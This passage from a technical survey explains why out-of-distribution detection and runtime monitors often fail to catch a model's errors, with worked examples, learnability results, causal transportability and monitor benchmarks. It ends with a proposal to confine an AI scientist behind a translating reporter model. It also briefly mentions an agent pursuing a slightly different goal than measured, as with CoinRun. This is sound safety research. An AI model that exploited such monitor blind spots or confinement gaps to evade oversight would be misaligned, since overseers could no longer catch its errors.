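R_in is the share of familiar inputs that h rejects or puts in the wrong category, and R_out is the share of foreign inputs that it accepts. A "world" is one distribution of familiar inputs paired with one of foreign inputs. OOD detection is learnable over a collection of worlds if some method, after n training examples, has an expected error within ε(n) of the best available rule's in every world, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The best available rule may still make errors.

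A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose there are only three possible inputs, and training shows input a 90% of the time, b 10% of the time and c never. In the c-world, every foreign input looks like c. In the b-world, every foreign input looks like b. Familiar and foreign inputs are equally common in use, so α is 0.5. The system should obviously accept a and reject c, which leaves only b to decide:

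| Rule | Error in the c-world | Error in the b-world |
|---|---|---|
| Accept b | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reject b | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the b-world, accepting b lets in every foreign input, which gives an error of 0.5 × 1, while rejecting b gives an error of only 0.05. In the c-world, rejecting b turns away a tenth of the familiar inputs without keeping out any foreign ones. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a million more examples would show very precisely that b turns up 10% of the time, but not which world the system is in. The system could hedge by rejecting b at random 90% of the time, but its error in each world would still be 0.045 above the best achievable there, and any other probability of rejecting b would make that gap larger in one of the worlds.

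A British speed limit sign is a real example of a foreign input for a detector trained in France, because the detector has no category for the sign's meaning.

Even a system that knew it was in the b-world might not know whether to accept b if it didn't know α. Accepting b there gives a loss of α, and rejecting it gives a loss of 0.1 × (1 − α), so rejection is better only when more than an eleventh of the inputs are foreign. Nobody knows beforehand how often foreign inputs will turn up, so Fang and colleagues require a method to work for every value of α.

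There is a proof that no method can use training data to identify foreign inputs across all possible worlds. It applies whenever the system has at least two rules to choose from that differ in which inputs they accept. Detection fails because familiar and foreign inputs can overlap, so the same input could be either.

### When familiar and foreign inputs never coincide

Even if no input can be both within the domain and foreign to it, a system may fail to detect foreign inputs, because its finite set of training examples leaves gaps where those inputs may lie.

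Suppose the inputs are serial numbers from one to a million. One number is foreign, and all the others are familiar and equally common. A system sees 1,000 training examples and then accepts some share m of the numbers it has not seen. If familiar and foreign inputs are equally common in use, and the foreign number could be anywhere, the expected error is about

½ · (1 − m) + ½ · m = ½,

whatever m is. The system might as well toss a coin. Here more data would eventually help, because after 4.6 million examples the system would have seen about 99% of the familiar numbers. It could then accept only those and reject the rest.

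Fang and colleagues prove that this is typical. For common kinds of neural network, detection is learnable over all worlds without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Images meet the first condition, but this helps little because there are far too many possible images to memorise. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, can take about 10^7,398 forms.

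In ordinary learning, by contrast, enough labelled examples will always produce a good classifier if the set of available rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is a measure of flexibility, defined as the size of the largest group of inputs that the rules can divide into two classes in every possible way. Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension does not give the same guarantee for OOD detection. They had conjectured that it would whenever some available rule makes no errors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved this with a set of rules much like those in the serial-number example. Each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except a single number, and the set has a VC dimension of 1.

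Some extra assumptions make detection learnable again. Fang and colleagues show that if the collection of worlds contains only finitely many distributions of familiar inputs, success depends on a compatibility condition, which requires a single rule that is almost as good as possible both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of foreign input that might accompany them. The three-input example meets this condition if someone can rule out the b-world, because a rule that accepts a and b then makes no errors. It also helps to assume that familiar and foreign inputs together cover the whole space fairly evenly. Inputs must then occur even in regions without training examples, and those inputs are probably foreign.

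Garov and Chaudhuri add a distinction that makes the theory less bleak. The definition above demands that some fixed number of examples be enough in every world, which they call uniform learnability. In the non-uniform version, the learner must always stop eventually with a good rule, but may need far more examples in some worlds than in others. This is what they found:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
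|---|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign inputs never coincide | No | No |
| Foreign inputs are more than a distance τ from all familiar ones | Yes | If the familiar region also has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes gradually | Yes | If the familiar region also has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex (has no dents or holes) | No | No |
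| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density, so none of them pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No |

The two rows on convex regions apply when inputs have at least two features.

If every foreign input is farther than τ from every training example, the learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. It then never accepts a foreign input, but it may reject familiar ones. It can measure how often by drawing fresh familiar inputs and counting how many fall outside the balls. When the count is low enough, it stops.

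If the region of familiar inputs is convex, the system can accept everything between its training examples. This fails when most familiar inputs lie on the region's edge. Suppose 99% of them lie on a circle and 1% inside it. However many training examples the system has, the polygon they form touches the circle only at its corners, so the system rejects 99% of new familiar inputs.

Even if a problem is learnable in principle, learning it may take too many examples to be practical. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the learner needs an example in every cell of side 0.1, two features give it 100 cells to fill, and ten features give it ten billion.

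Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. That seems plausible, but the learner has to be given τ in advance, because the training data contain no foreign inputs from which it could work out how far away they will be. For images, someone also has to choose how to measure distance. Two photographs of the same stop sign can differ in almost every pixel, so detectors usually measure distance between features that a network has learned rather than between pixels.

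### What trained networks fail to notice

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, researchers from New York University and Capital One report what can go wrong with learned features. They trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each image by how far its features lay from those of the training images, adjusting for how much each feature normally varies.

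The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image is scored as more foreign than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC for dogs was 0.537.

Dogs and cats look different, and a network trained to tell them apart would have separated them easily. This network only had to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. In terms of the theory, the familiar and foreign images did not overlap, but the network's features for them did, and no method that uses only those features can undo the overlap.

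The team then asked how much of the error comes from missing information and how much from using the information badly. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained a simple classifier on the networks' features for both familiar and foreign images, labeled as such. A real detector would not have these labels, so the team used this classifier, which they called an oracle, to estimate the best that a detector could do with the features. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder collections of foreign images from familiar ones, because the features lacked some of the necessary information.

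To test the other possibility, the team again used foreign images, this time to find the few combinations of features that best separated them from familiar images. They discarded the rest and measured distances as before. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, so the networks had often learned useful features, but irrelevant ones had obscured them in the distance measurement. However, the best features for detecting one collection of foreign images made detection of other collections worse, so a developer can't know which features to keep without knowing what kind of foreign images to expect.

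The oracle's score improved slowly as networks got larger, and even with the largest one tested, it was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult collection.

Many detectors use the network's confidence instead of distances, but confidence can be low on familiar images. For example, a classifier may be unsure which label to give a photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup. When the team tested how well these detectors separated familiar images with several correct labels from foreign images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Confidence can also be high on foreign images. With the cut-off set to keep 95% of familiar images, the confidence-based detectors let through more than 60% of foreign images on average across 14 networks.

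The team found similar results with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs, but its confidence scores failed to flag more than 90% of the pairs from two other collections as unfamiliar. One of those collections poses the same task, so the model may have got many of its pairs right, which would make the failure to flag them less serious.

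Several popular remedies also disappointed:

- **An extra category for foreign inputs.** The team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a varied set of foreign images.** This improved detection of most new categories, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories in unfamiliar styles or conditions.
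- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as the familiar training data grow, so detection got worse with more data.

A more principled idea is to model the distribution of familiar inputs and reject whatever is improbable under it. Even a perfect model of that kind can be a poor detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign ones come from an identical curve centred on 2. A detector that knows the familiar curve exactly treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although foreign inputs are almost never near −2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that simply treats larger numbers as more suspicious gets 0.92, but choosing it requires knowing on which side the foreign inputs lie. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is foreign are proportional to

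p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar),

and training data reveal only the bottom half of this fraction.

The team chose many of these cases to expose failures. Detectors do better when foreign inputs are very different from familiar ones, but inputs that differ only slightly matter most in practice, since a self-driving car is more likely to meet an unusual vehicle than a page of handwriting. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) argues that a system should instead reject the inputs it is likely to get wrong, whether or not they are foreign.

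### What unlabelled inputs from the new setting add

A system in use soon collects many inputs from its new setting, although nobody has labelled them. In the three-input example, these would tell the c-world from the b-world at once. But there is also a drift world, in which no inputs are foreign and b has merely become more common:

| World | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
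| c-world | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| b-world | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Drift world | 45% | 55% | 0% |

The system should reject b in the b-world and accept it in the drift world, but it cannot tell from unlabelled inputs which world it is in.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a general theorem of this kind for detectors that adjust themselves using unlabelled inputs. Suppose 10% of new inputs are foreign and score the same as the most unusual 5% of familiar inputs. Inputs with these scores then make up 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of the total. Harmless drift could produce exactly the same scores, so the detector can't tell the two cases apart. If it may flag at most 5% of inputs under drift, it can flag only 5 in every 14.5 of the inputs with these scores, so it catches at most 34% of the foreign inputs when they are present.

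An older theory of learning under distribution shift, which Shai Ben-David and others began to develop in 2006, makes it clear which part of the error unlabelled data can reveal. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a current form of the bound:

error in the new setting ≤ error in training + λ + discrepancy.

The learned rule h may disagree with another rule f more often on new inputs than on training inputs. The discrepancy is the largest such increase in the disagreement rate across all rules f in some class. Estimating it requires no labels. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on training and new inputs that any single rule in the class can achieve, so it is small if one rule works well on both.

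Suppose a French detector reads every French sign correctly and is then used in Britain, where the images are the same but the 20% that show speed limits mean something else. The training error and the discrepancy are both zero. Any rule that uses only the image must get those signs wrong in one country or the other, so λ is 0.2. The detector's error in Britain is also 0.2, and all of it is accounted for by λ, the only term that nobody can estimate without labels from Britain.

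Stavropoulos shows that a different training objective can remove the training error from the bound, but λ remains. Ben-David and others had already shown in 2010 that no useful guarantee is possible without some control over λ.

Much more is possible if the right answer to each input stays the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) assumes that one true rule f, from a known class, holds everywhere. Even then, according to earlier work by Ben-David and Urner, learning can be intractable in the worst case if the system must answer every input. Goldwasser and colleagues let it abstain. Their learner gets n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled ones from the new distribution Q, which can be anything. It must rarely abstain on inputs from P and rarely give a wrong answer on inputs from Q.

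The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches the class for a rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on many of the new inputs. The system abstains wherever the two disagree. The algorithm repeats this search until no remaining rule disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the new inputs.

The proof that this works relies on h getting every training example right, which means the true rule f agrees with h on all of them. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs that it still answers, f would be a rule of the kind the algorithm searches for, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Like a KWIK learner, Rejectron abstains where the training data do not determine the answer, rather than where an input looks unusual.

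The unlabelled inputs matter because errors can cluster. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 would have seen no cases of COVID-19. Each new scan might look unremarkable alone, but a large group of similar scans that all fall in the same gap in the training data is suspicious. Without seeing the group, a system would have to reject every input that fell in even a small gap, or risk having most of its new inputs fall into one.

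Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version on handwriting. They trained a classifier on lower-case letters and gave it a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. The system was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

The guarantee is expensive. For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of P that the system rejects is at most

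ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n,

and its error rate on Q is at most twice that. With d = 10 and δ = 5%, 100,000 examples of each kind give a rejection rate of up to 10% and an error rate of up to 20%. Getting these down to about 1% and 2% takes 10 million of each. Modern networks have VC dimensions so large that the formula tells us nothing about them. Nor does it limit how often the system abstains in the new setting, and if Q is completely different from P, it may reject everything. Rejections can also fall mainly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method to classify faces when the training data contain few people with dark skin.

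In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the system accepts or rejects a new setting as a whole instead of judging single inputs. If it accepts, its error there must be low. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept. A robotaxi company might want a test like this before opening in another city.

Suppose the true rule divides a plane in two with a straight line through the origin, and the training data fix the line's direction to within one degree either way. The data then determine the right answer everywhere except in two wedges, which contain about 1% of the directions. The system measures what share of unlabelled inputs from the new setting fall in the wedges. It can accept the new setting if 1% do, but should refuse to work there if 30% do. For more complicated rules, Klivans and colleagues compare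 averages of the features, and of products of features, between the two settings. When no rule fits both settings perfectly, the guarantee again worsens in proportion to λ, and they prove that this is unavoidable.

These tests run quickly only when the training inputs have a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows why some such condition is needed. Without it, any efficient method for rejecting whole settings could be converted into an efficient method for rejecting single inputs. Even for rules that are a single straight boundary, rejecting single inputs is known to be at least as hard as a learning problem that researchers have long failed to solve efficiently. The paper also shows that a learner can learn such boundaries efficiently from any training distribution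 if it may ask for the right answers to inputs of its own choice before it sees the new setting.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the tests to neural networks with one hidden layer, without assuming anything about the new inputs. Networks that drive cars have many more layers, so nobody can yet give such a certificate for them.

### Could a cautious method keep extending itself?

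In the best cases above, a system answers some questions that its training data do not contain, and never gives a wrong answer. Some alignment researchers have argued that no method is likely to achieve this in every case.

In one thought experiment, a machine guards a diamond and must report whether the diamond is still in its vault. People can label the easy cases, and a training method learns from these. The method must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people could not label. Developers can then add the new cases to the training data and run the method again. Each round adds at least one correct "yes" and no false ones, so the combined result is also safe. If the process stops only when nothing is left to add, the final system answers every question correctly, however strange the case.

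The researchers find this hard to believe, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people care about. Suppose a machine could turn objects into their mirror images, down to the molecules. A mirrored diamond would be as good as the original. A mirrored dog might look healthy but starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. A system that has seen only ordinary diamonds and dogs would have to treat these cases differently, and it is unclear how it would have learned to. The researchers conclude that no automatic method can meet both requirements from a narrow set of examples, though they concede they have not proved it.

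One reply is that a program could keep improving forever without ever covering every case. Suppose it can classify essays of up to 100,000 characters, and in each round of improvement it learns to handle longer essays by deleting one more blank space from the end. Each round would add new cases, since essays can end in any number of spaces, but the program would never learn to classify an essay over 100,000 characters that ends in a word.

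Other critics object to treating the system's own answers as new data, because those answers contain only information already in the original examples and their errors can accumulate. If each round has an independent 99.9% chance of adding only correct answers, the chance that 1,000 rounds all do so is about 37%. The researchers suggested using several systems with different sensors and accepting an answer only when all the systems agree. But systems that learned from the same cases may well make the same mistakes.

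A more direct objection doesn't need the repetition. If two worlds agree on every easy case but differ on a hard one, as in the three-input example, no method can safely answer "yes" to the hard one. This argument rules out only an absolute guarantee. Ordinary learning doesn't offer one, so the argument doesn't rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, although the researchers worried that it would.

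Drawing balls around training examples is a cautious method that can work once and fail when repeated. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, foreign ones start at 11.5, and the learner knows that the two are more than 1 apart. With enough examples, it can safely accept almost everything from −1 to 11. If it then treats those numbers as training examples and draws new balls around them, it will accept numbers up to 12, including some foreign ones. The second step is unsafe because the guarantee covers only numbers within 1 of a real familiar input, and some of the new balls are centered on numbers that were accepted but aren't familiar, such as 11.

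The argument assumes that the guarantee still holds each time the training set grows, which is a much stronger requirement than being right about a few new cases. A conservative concept or a KWIK learner can avoid this problem by stopping when the original examples no longer determine the answer. It can do so only because its designers specified which rules it should consider, and they might not have thought of the mirrored dog.

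## Does knowing how a model decides show where it is right?

Knowing how a model decides is not enough to show where its decisions are right, though it can greatly reduce what people need to find out. For example, a car might have a decision rule that anyone can fully understand. It stops at a corner if it sees a red octagon there and drives on if it doesn't. The car drives in two towns, Ashby and Barton. In both, cars must stop at 20% of the corners, and each of these has a stop sign. In Barton, a pizza chain has also put up red octagonal adverts at 10% of the corners, chosen at random.

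The car makes no errors in Ashby. In Barton it also stops at the adverts, and at 80% of those corners it should have driven on, so it is wrong at 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of all corners. The rule and the machinery that carries it out are the same in both towns, and only the corners differ. Someone could therefore learn everything about the rule by studying the car and still know nothing about the corners, and the same is true if the car studies itself. The car might know about the pizza chain from some other source, but that would be knowledge about Barton rather than about the car.

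Knowing how a system works does sometimes show where it is right or wrong. Programmers can prove that a sorting program gives the right answer for every list, because they can state exactly what a sorted list is. Anyone who knew that the line-fitting transformer capped its output could work out that it is wrong about steep enough lines. Mathematics determines the right answers in both cases, whereas the town council determines the right answer for a stop sign.

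### Which facts to check

Someone who knows the rule does at least know what to ask about Barton. The car's error rate there is

P*(red octagon, no need to stop) + P*(no red octagon, need to stop),

where the star marks a probability in the new town. The council and the advertising companies could probably supply both numbers from their records. An engineer who did not know the rule could still measure the error rate by testing the car at random corners, but by Hoeffding's inequality it would take about 18,000 corners to get within one percentage point. The engineer would also have no idea whether new bus shelters or street lamps made it necessary to test again.

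This is a good reason to look for a model's limits in the model itself, as Ryan and McDermid propose. But the reply works only if the engineer knows every feature the rule uses. It is also harder to apply when a feature is only a proxy for what matters, because it may be unclear which facts to check.

### Deciding whether a conclusion carries over

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give a method for deciding whether a conclusion from one setting carries over to another, which they call transportability. The method starts with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The analyst then adds a marker S, with an arrow to every variable that might be produced differently in the new setting. Leaving out an arrow from S means assuming that the variable is produced the same way in both settings.

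For the two towns, the diagram could be

need to stop → red octagon ← advert ← S

According to this diagram, a red octagon appears wherever the council or the pizza chain puts one, and the towns differ only in their adverts. No arrow connects the adverts with the need to stop, so an advert is equally likely at every corner. The error rate in Barton is then

P*(advert) · P(error | advert) + P*(no advert) · P(error | no advert) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8%.

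Only the starred terms have to come from Barton, and someone can find them by counting adverts there. Ashby has no adverts, so its data show only how often the car is wrong where there is no advert. But anyone who knows the car's rule can tell, without an experiment, that it would stop at an advert.

If Barton's council might use a different stop sign, S needs a second arrow, to "red octagon". The calculation is then unreliable until someone finds out which signs the council uses.

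Pearl and Bareinboim's own examples are medical. Researchers in Los Angeles run a randomised trial of a treatment and measure its effect in each age group. They want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in age, the answer is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z), summing over the age groups z.

Here y is recovery, and do(x) means the researchers assign the treatment instead of letting patients choose it. Suppose the treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 50% of older ones. If 70% of patients in Los Angeles are younger, the treatment cures 71% of patients there. If 40% of patients in New York are younger, it cures 62% of them.

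Suppose the researchers recorded how well people speak English instead of their age. Language skill has no effect on recovery, but it varies with age. If New Yorkers speak better English, they may be older, in which case the cure rate will probably differ. Or they may be the same age and have learned English sooner, in which case the 71% carries over. The recorded data could be the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

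Learned rules often rely on stand-ins of this kind, such as the snow that an image classifier used as evidence of a bear. If a new collection of photographs contains less snow, it may contain fewer bears, or its bears may have been photographed in summer. The classifier can handle only the first change. *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (2022) discusses a similar case, in which waterbirds appear mostly against water in one setting and mostly against land in another.

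The method requires a lot of knowledge. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing a diagram for one setting is easier than knowing what might differ between two. If S has an arrow to every variable, nothing carries over from one setting to the other. With a neural network that processes camera images, somebody must first work out which nameable things in the scene it responds to, because its inputs are pixels.

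### Three classifiers with nothing left to discover

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) applies the method to the error rate of an existing classifier. In one example, a yes-or-no answer depends on ten visible causes and a hidden factor that reverses the answer 20% of the time. Two more inputs are available. W is a reading of the hidden factor that is very accurate in the two settings that supply the data but useless in the new one. Z is a consequence of the answer, as a fever is of an infection, and arises in the same way in every setting.

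| What the classifier uses | Error in setting 1 | Error in setting 2 | Error in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Each classifier is a one-line formula, so people know everything about how it decides. To fill in the last column, they also need to know that W becomes useless in the new setting and that Z still depends on the answer as before. A general preference for certain kinds of feature would not be enough. People often recommend relying on direct causes because their effects tend to be stable, and the second classifier's error rate is the same everywhere. But the third classifier ignores the causes and is far more accurate.

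Often the diagram and the data do not determine the error rate in the new setting. Jalaldoust and colleagues then calculate the highest rate compatible with both. This is possible because hidden causes can matter in only a limited number of ways. With one yes-or-no input, they can make the answer always yes, always no, the same as the input, or its opposite. Two possible inputs and four possible responses make eight combinations, so eight probabilities describe every possible world. A program can search the possible values of these probabilities for the worst case, subject to whatever the diagram says the settings share. The resulting figure would be useful in a safety case, but its reliability depends on the diagram being correct.

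### Predicting what a system will do

Engineers often know much less than this about a system and have to judge it by its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind work out how much observers can predict about a system in a new setting if they have watched it only in an old one. They assume a very competent system, whose internal model gives the correct probability of each outcome after each decision in the old setting, and which always chooses the decision it predicts will turn out best. They assume that the observers know these probabilities too.

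In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Some patients then start to take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had anyway. Two different causal models of the illness fit the old data perfectly:

| Situation | Recovery with A | Recovery with B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
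| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observers cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so they cannot predict its choice. They do know that among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at the new level, treatment B worked for all and treatment A for half. This group alone gives B a lead of 20 percentage points across all patients. The second drug might have any effect on the other 60%, so they could shift that lead by up to 60 points in either direction. The AI's estimate of B's lead over A must therefore lie between −40 and +80 points.

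The observers could rule out A only if B's lead among the first group were larger than the whole second group. If 90% of patients had already had the new blood pressure, a lead of just over 10 points would be enough. Predictions from behaviour therefore work best when people have already seen most of the new setting.

Observing the AI in several settings narrows the range. The range widens if the AI pursues a slightly different goal from the one people measure, as the CoinRun program did. Bellot and colleagues prove that if people know only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, then they cannot rule out any decision, however long they have watched the AI.

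Bellot and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to people's ignorance of the mechanisms inside the AI. If the observers could see which causal model it had learned, they would know which treatment it would choose. But neither they nor the AI would know whether that choice was right, because that depends on what the second drug does to real patients, and the old data fit both models. Access to the AI's internals would still show that its choice depends on an untested belief about the second drug, so doctors would know which trial to run.

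### Do detectors of unusual inputs catch errors?

Nobody has a reliable causal diagram for everything a camera might show a network, so engineers build monitors, many of which look for unusual inputs. These monitors often miss such inputs, as with the network that classed dogs as familiar images. Another question is how much detecting unusual inputs would help, even if monitors did it reliably.

Guérin and colleagues tested this on three collections of small images, with two networks for each. They gave each network nine kinds of unusual input, which made 54 cases in total. Three kinds were images from categories the network did not have, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three were adversarial examples.

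They first simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unusual image and accepted every familiar one. When the unusual images came from new categories, which the network always gets wrong, the median share of errors the detector caught was below 93%. The errors it missed were on familiar images. With altered images and adversarial examples, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network got right. For example, in an equal mix of original CIFAR-10 images and copies at three times the brightness, a perfect detector of brightened images would catch 88% of the errors, but the network would be right on more than half of the images it rejected.

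Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. The results depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unusual inputs or on detecting errors, so a developer who chose a monitor by the usual benchmark could easily pick the wrong one. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, records the range of each internal feature across the training images in a category. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects any image whose features fall outside it. When the team built simple boxes from only the training images that the network had classified correctly, the monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. The improvement is small, but it came from knowing which images this particular network got wrong.

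Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, found a similar mismatch in medicine. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. Then they tested them on 478 images that did contain these things. They compared 16 methods, some of which use the network's confidence and some its internal features. These are the AUROC scores of one typical method of each kind, where 0.5 is random guessing:

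| Images | Method | Finding unusual images | Finding wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Distance between internal features | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Skin | Confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Breast | Distance between internal features | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Breast | Confidence | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The distance method was much better at detecting the rulers and annotations, but on breast images it was barely better than guessing at detecting wrong diagnoses. Monitoring a network's internal activity does not help much with finding errors if the monitor only measures how unusual that activity is.

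Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited the ruler or annotation out of a copy of each image to see how it had affected the diagnosis. Sometimes it had made the network more confident. Some diagnoses were right only because the ruler was there, and after the team discarded the least confident diagnoses, these made up a larger share of the ones left on such images. Someone who knew about the ruler's influence would expect trouble at a clinic whose rulers look different. They couldn't learn this from the error rate, which counts those diagnoses as correct.

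Every monitor also needs a cut-off. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* compared ways of setting it across 216 combinations of monitor and threat. The best results came from tuning the cut-off on examples of the same threat the monitor would later face. Without such examples, tuning on familiar images plus examples of eight other threats was no better than using familiar images alone on one measure of performance, and worse on another. As in Barton, researchers needed a fact about the new setting to get the best results.

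### Three monitors on one task

Dario and colleagues gave three kinds of monitor the task of catching their runway detector's errors. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie inside the approach cone. The distribution monitor compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with their usual range in the training images. The scope monitor draws boxes around the network's internal features, using only the features from its correct detections.

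The last two columns of this table follow from the team's figures:

| Monitor | Errors rejected (share of all images) | Right answers rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among rejected images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

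The detector was wrong on about 20% of images overall, so if a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be errors. The ODD and distribution monitors did hardly better than that. The scope monitor, the only one that uses information from inside the network, did clearly better, although most of its rejections were false alarms. Together the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images, and the detector was still wrong on nearly 18% of the rest. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

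The scope monitor lost its advantage when the team corrupted the images with fog, blur, noise or extra brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong about 82% of the images. The distribution monitor rejected every image, while the scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors. The scope monitor depends on features that the network computes, and the noise had disturbed those as well. The distribution monitor also missed many errors under a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, catching only about 16% of them.

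These were simple monitors on one small network, so better ones may work much better. But the pattern makes sense, because a monitor inside the network can pick up signs of trouble in an ordinary-looking image, while one outside it still works when the network's features are no longer reliable.

### Checking for the features that a model relies on

Valentin and colleagues have tried more directly to turn knowledge of how a model decides into a limit on its use. Their model marks the four corners of a runway in an image so that an aircraft can use them to calculate its position. A monitor discards the model's answer if the internal features that the model relies on are absent.

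The model divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers. The team built a dictionary of 512 patterns, so that a weighted sum of at most eight of them approximates the description of any patch. To find out which patterns concern runways, they compared how common each pattern was in their four image sources, which show runways in different visual styles. They classified patterns that were about equally common in all four as content, and those concentrated in one or two as style. They put the dividing line at the median, so half of the patterns counted as content. Several of these responded to recognisable parts of a runway, such as the markings at its start. About 82% of the weight in the model's final step fell on content patterns.

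The monitor calculates a probability that the model can handle the image:

p = σ(b + Σ βⱼ · aⱼ).

Here aⱼ is 1 if pattern j is present and 0 otherwise, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The team required b to be zero or negative and every βⱼ to be zero or positive. The monitor is therefore biased towards discarding the answer, and each pattern it finds can only count in favour of keeping it. Training selected 34 of the 512 patterns, and 78% of these were content patterns. The monitor's AUROC was 0.96.

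The score is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The images the monitor had to reject were crops that left out all four corners of the runway, so no model could have marked the corners. The result shows the monitor can detect whether a runway is in view. Valentin and colleagues did not test whether it detects when the model marks a visible runway in the wrong place. The model's median error was 1.9 pixels, but some difficult images raised the mean to 4.4. An error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

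The team also trained a version of the model from scratch, whereas the first version had already been trained on a large general collection of images. The new version put about 80% of its weight on content patterns, nearly the same share as the first, but its mean error was 7.4 pixels. Two models can rely on relevant features about equally and still differ greatly in accuracy.

The division into content and style also depends on the four sources. Valentin and colleagues point out that all four might share something irrelevant, such as clear skies. A pattern that responds to clear skies would then count as content, and the monitor might treat good weather as evidence that the model can find the runway. An engineer who looked at patches containing this pattern could spot the mistake, but only if they knew that aircraft also land under cloud.

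## Can a language model be confined to one language or topic?

A language looks like a domain whose borders are already defined. It has dictionaries and grammars, and a system can usually identify it from the text alone. A company that has tested its chatbot only in English can have it answer messages in English and pass all others to a person. This rule also prevents some concept shift. *Horká čokoláda* means a cup of hot chocolate in Czech and a bar of dark chocolate in Slovak, so an ordering system that had learned Czech would get some Slovak orders wrong.

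### A scientist that knows only Sumerian

*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, a half-serious online post, takes this idea furthest. Developers would translate a large collection of scientific texts into Sumerian, train a model, the scientist, on nothing else, and keep it in a secure computer system. A second, less capable model, the reporter, would translate the scientist's output into English only if it concerned medical research. People could communicate with the scientist only through the reporter.

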